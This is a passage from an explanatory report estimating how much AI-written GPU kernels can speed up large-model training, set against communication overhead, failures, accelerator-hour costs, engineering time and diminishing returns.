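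A test by Agarwal and colleagues suggests that better tile sizes often add very little speed. They tried 12 tile configurations for each of nine generated kernels. Using the best configuration for each kernel made the set 1.2% faster overall, and for seven of the nine, the original configuration was already the best or within 2% of it. Each of these kernels had one fixed input size, whereas Google's rule had to work for many shapes, which leaves more room for bad choices.

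Still, even a very small gain in the tuned libraries would matter. A 2% speedup of everything in the optimal group would save 1.3% of the Qwen training step, more than all the expected gains in the addressable group. Systems such as CUDA-L2, which tries to beat cuBLAS at 16-bit matrix multiplication, could therefore be more important for training than the many agents that fuse small operations.

### Communication and waiting in large runs

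A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers divide it over hundreds or thousands of them. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which describes training on Huawei's Ascend chips, splits the time of a training step into four parts:

step time = computation + exposed communication + pipeline bubbles + idle time

Exposed communication is the time a chip sits idle while waiting for data from other chips. Pipeline bubbles are idle time that arises when different chips hold different layers, because the later layers have to wait for the earlier ones. A faster computation kernel shortens only the time spent on computation.

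Communication between chips can take up a large share of training time. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) examines five production jobs on 384 to 1,664 GPUs, in which communication took up to 20%, 27%, 53%, 43% and 55% of the time. The problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to be sent between chips. In *DisagMoE* (2026), this exchange took 22% of training time on one machine and nearly 78% on eight.

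Engineers can hide much of the communication by having the chips compute at the same time. According to NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), this cut the time spent on the exchange between experts from 30–40% of each step to under 5% when training DeepSeek-V3 on H100s. However, the method reserves 20 of each GPU's processors for communication, which makes matrix multiplication about 20% less efficient.

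Overlapping computation with communication can also reduce the time a faster kernel saves. If a layer runs 10 ms of computation and 9 ms of communication at the same time, it takes 10 ms. If better kernels cut the computation to 8 ms, the layer still takes 9 ms because of the communication, so the 2 ms cut saves only 1 ms.

A faster kernel also saves no time when the CPU can't launch kernels fast enough. If the CPU needs 10 microseconds to launch each kernel and the kernel runs for 6, the GPU sits idle for 4. If the kernel is sped up to run in 3, the GPU sits idle for 7. Fusing two kernels into one does help, because it removes a launch. NVIDIA reports that launch overhead often becomes the main bottleneck in mixture-of-experts training, which uses many small kernels.

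### Failures and repeated work

Chips also lose time between steps. When one fails, the others usually have to stop until the developers replace it or restart the job. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Meta's training of Llama 3, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. The table compares this run with figures from *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) and *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), by researchers at Meta and elsewhere. Each company defines productive time a little differently.

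| Run | Chips | Productive share of the time |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, three-month job | 9,600 GPUs | up to 97% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | several groups of 8,960 TPUs | 93.4% |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 H100s | over 90% |
| Meta, all GPUs stop after a failure | about 100,000 GPUs | 44% |
| Meta, only the affected group stops | about 100,000 GPUs | 80% |

Raising the productive share from 44% to 80% cuts the time for the same amount of training by 45%. Matching that with faster kernels would take about 60 successive savings of 1%. Even in the Gemini run, where failures wasted much less time, about 4.5% of the computed steps were repeats or steps that Google later discarded. Avoiding all of them would save more than four times as much as AlphaEvolve's kernel did.

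In a hypothetical example, a training job occupies its chips for 100 hours and loses 10 of them to failures. Exposed communication takes 32% of the remaining 90 hours, leaving about 61 for computation. If addressable operations take 20% of that computation, or about 12 hours, and better kernels cut their time by 7%, the job finishes about 50 minutes sooner. This is 1.4% of the computation time but 0.9% of the whole job, because the job also includes time lost to failures and communication.

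The 32% is a measured figure from *MegaScale-MoE* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which reports that communication took this share of the training time for one of ByteDance's mixture-of-experts models on NVIDIA GPUs. That share may not have been typical, and the researchers went on to hide most of the communication time by overlapping it with computation.

### What large runs leave for kernels

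Other evidence suggests that large modern models have more room for kernel gains than the Qwen profile implies. Matrix multiplication took about 70% of the execution time in Llama 3 405B but less than 50% in DeepSeek-V3, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 small experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, and a typical expert receives only about 128 tokens at a time, too few to use the Tensor Cores fully. Sorting and routing the tokens adds about 9% to the time per layer even after NVIDIA's optimizations. The addressable share may therefore shrink with model size only in models that use all their weights for every token.

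Faster kernels for new kinds of attention could also save training time. In the DeepSeek-V4 models described in *SLAI T-Rex*, sparse attention skips most pairs of tokens, which saves arithmetic but requires the chip to collect scattered pieces of data. The sparse attention kernels took about a quarter of the computation time, more than all the main matrix multiplications together. One type of arithmetic unit was active for only about 9.5% of the kernels' running time. Doubling the kernels' speed would cut computation time by about an eighth.

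Kernels can also reduce communication time. Jin and colleagues fused data transfers into computation kernels, so a GPU could start on the first pieces of data while the rest were arriving. This shortened training steps by 7.1% to 12.9%. Their complete system, most of which deals with communication, trained a model with 352 billion weights 1.88 times as fast as NVIDIA's open-source software at the time. These gains are much larger than 1%, but AI agents are still poor at this kind of work. On ParallelKernelBench, the best model solved fewer than a third of the multi-GPU tasks on the first attempt.

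There is still a lot of room to speed up training. Developers measure it by utilization, the useful arithmetic a run performs as a share of what its chips could do at peak rate. ByteDance reached 55.2% on 12,288 GPUs with an earlier system, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for training on NVIDIA's newer B300 GPUs, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. A run at 21% would be almost five times as fast on a perfect system with the same arithmetic and precision. These figures don't show how much of the loss comes from slow kernels rather than communication, idle time and other causes.

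### From percentages to accelerator-hours

An accelerator-hour is one chip working for one hour. A training run that uses 10,000 chips for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, takes 10 million accelerator-hours. Cutting the training time by 1% would finish the run ten hours sooner and save 100,000 accelerator-hours, worth $200,000 at an assumed price of $2 each.

Real training runs vary a lot in size. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) gives 2.788 million GPU-hours for training DeepSeek-V3, so a 1% saving would have been about 28,000 GPU-hours. Meta used 16,384 GPUs during 54 days of training Llama 3, or about 21 million GPU-hours, and 1% of that is 212,000 GPU-hours.

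The chip time used to find the faster kernel has to be subtracted from these totals. Google's search for faster encryption kernels used at most 2,400 chip-hours. If a search of that size led to a 1% saving, it would save more time than it used on any run of more than 240,000 chip-hours. On the run of 10 million hours, it would use up 2.4% of the saving. But a company that ran 50 such searches and found only one useful kernel would use 120,000 hours to save 100,000 on that run. It would save time overall only if later runs used the kernel too.

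### Engineers' time

Companies such as Google and Meta report both speedups and the engineering time that agents save. Zhang, Rahman and colleagues report that agents cut development time about tenfold and succeeded on more than 80% of the dozens of production kernels they tried. Saving engineering time doesn't by itself make a training run faster. If an agent produces the same kernel an engineer would have written, the company saves the engineer's time but no accelerator-hours.

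Cheaper engineering changes which gains are worth pursuing. At $150 an hour, eight weeks of an expert's work costs $48,000, the same as 24,000 accelerator-hours at $2 each. On the run of 10 million hours, a kernel that takes this long to write has to save at least 0.24% of the total to cover its cost. If an agent writes it for a few dollars and an engineer spends a day checking it, the cost falls to about $1,200, or 600 accelerator-hours, and a saving of 0.006% is enough. Agents may therefore shorten training mostly through many small improvements that no company would have paid an expert to make.

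Writing a kernel faster can also make training end sooner, but only if the run can't start without that kernel. In that case, an agent that writes it in a day instead of eight weeks saves almost eight weeks, compared with the ten hours saved by the 1% speedup in the example.

### Whether small gains compound

Savings on separate parts of a program compound when each one reduces the remaining time by the same percentage. Ten independent savings of 1% leave 0.99¹⁰ = 90.4% of the original time, a reduction of 9.6%. It takes 69 such savings to halve the time.

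The NanoGPT speedrun's 77 records cut training time 31-fold, with an average reduction of 4.4% per record. Many of the records changed the training method instead of the kernels. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) expresses GPU-hours as the arithmetic needed to reach the target divided by the useful arithmetic per GPU-hour, so gains from better methods and faster kernels multiply.

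Faster training could also help produce the next improvement. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and has sped up Gemini training. Suppose a 1% saving leads to a slightly better model that finds a further 0.5%, the next model finds 0.25%, and the savings keep halving. The total would approach 2%. The process would keep accelerating only if each round found more than the one before. Nobody has published the savings from a series of such rounds.

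The main reason to expect the gains to run out is that speeding up an operation can't save more time than the operation takes. If agents doubled the speed of everything in Qwen's addressable share of 16.1%, they would save about 8% of the original time. A second doubling would save only another 4%, and a third 2%, and each doubling is probably harder than the last. The hardware limit will stop further speedups well before the operations take no time at all.

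Repeated attempts at optimization have often found little further improvement. When Agarwal and colleagues asked models to improve 11 kernels that already worked, two rounds brought no overall speedup. The model returned one kernel unchanged, although it ran 67 times slower than the baseline. METR found that repeated agent runs on the speedrun mostly rediscover the same improvements. These results may reflect the limits of the models and prompts more than the limits of the kernels, since a kernel that slow certainly had room for improvement.

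New chips and new kinds of models keep creating more work for kernel writers. Jin and colleagues found that utilization fell across three types of NVIDIA GPU as the chips' arithmetic became faster, because memory had not sped up as much. Old kernels also lose much of their value when the hardware changes. For example, engineers needed two years to adapt FlashAttention to the H100. If agents cut training time by 10% on each generation of chips but have to start again on the next, the saving over untuned kernels stays at 10% rather than compounding to 19% on the second generation and 27% on the third.
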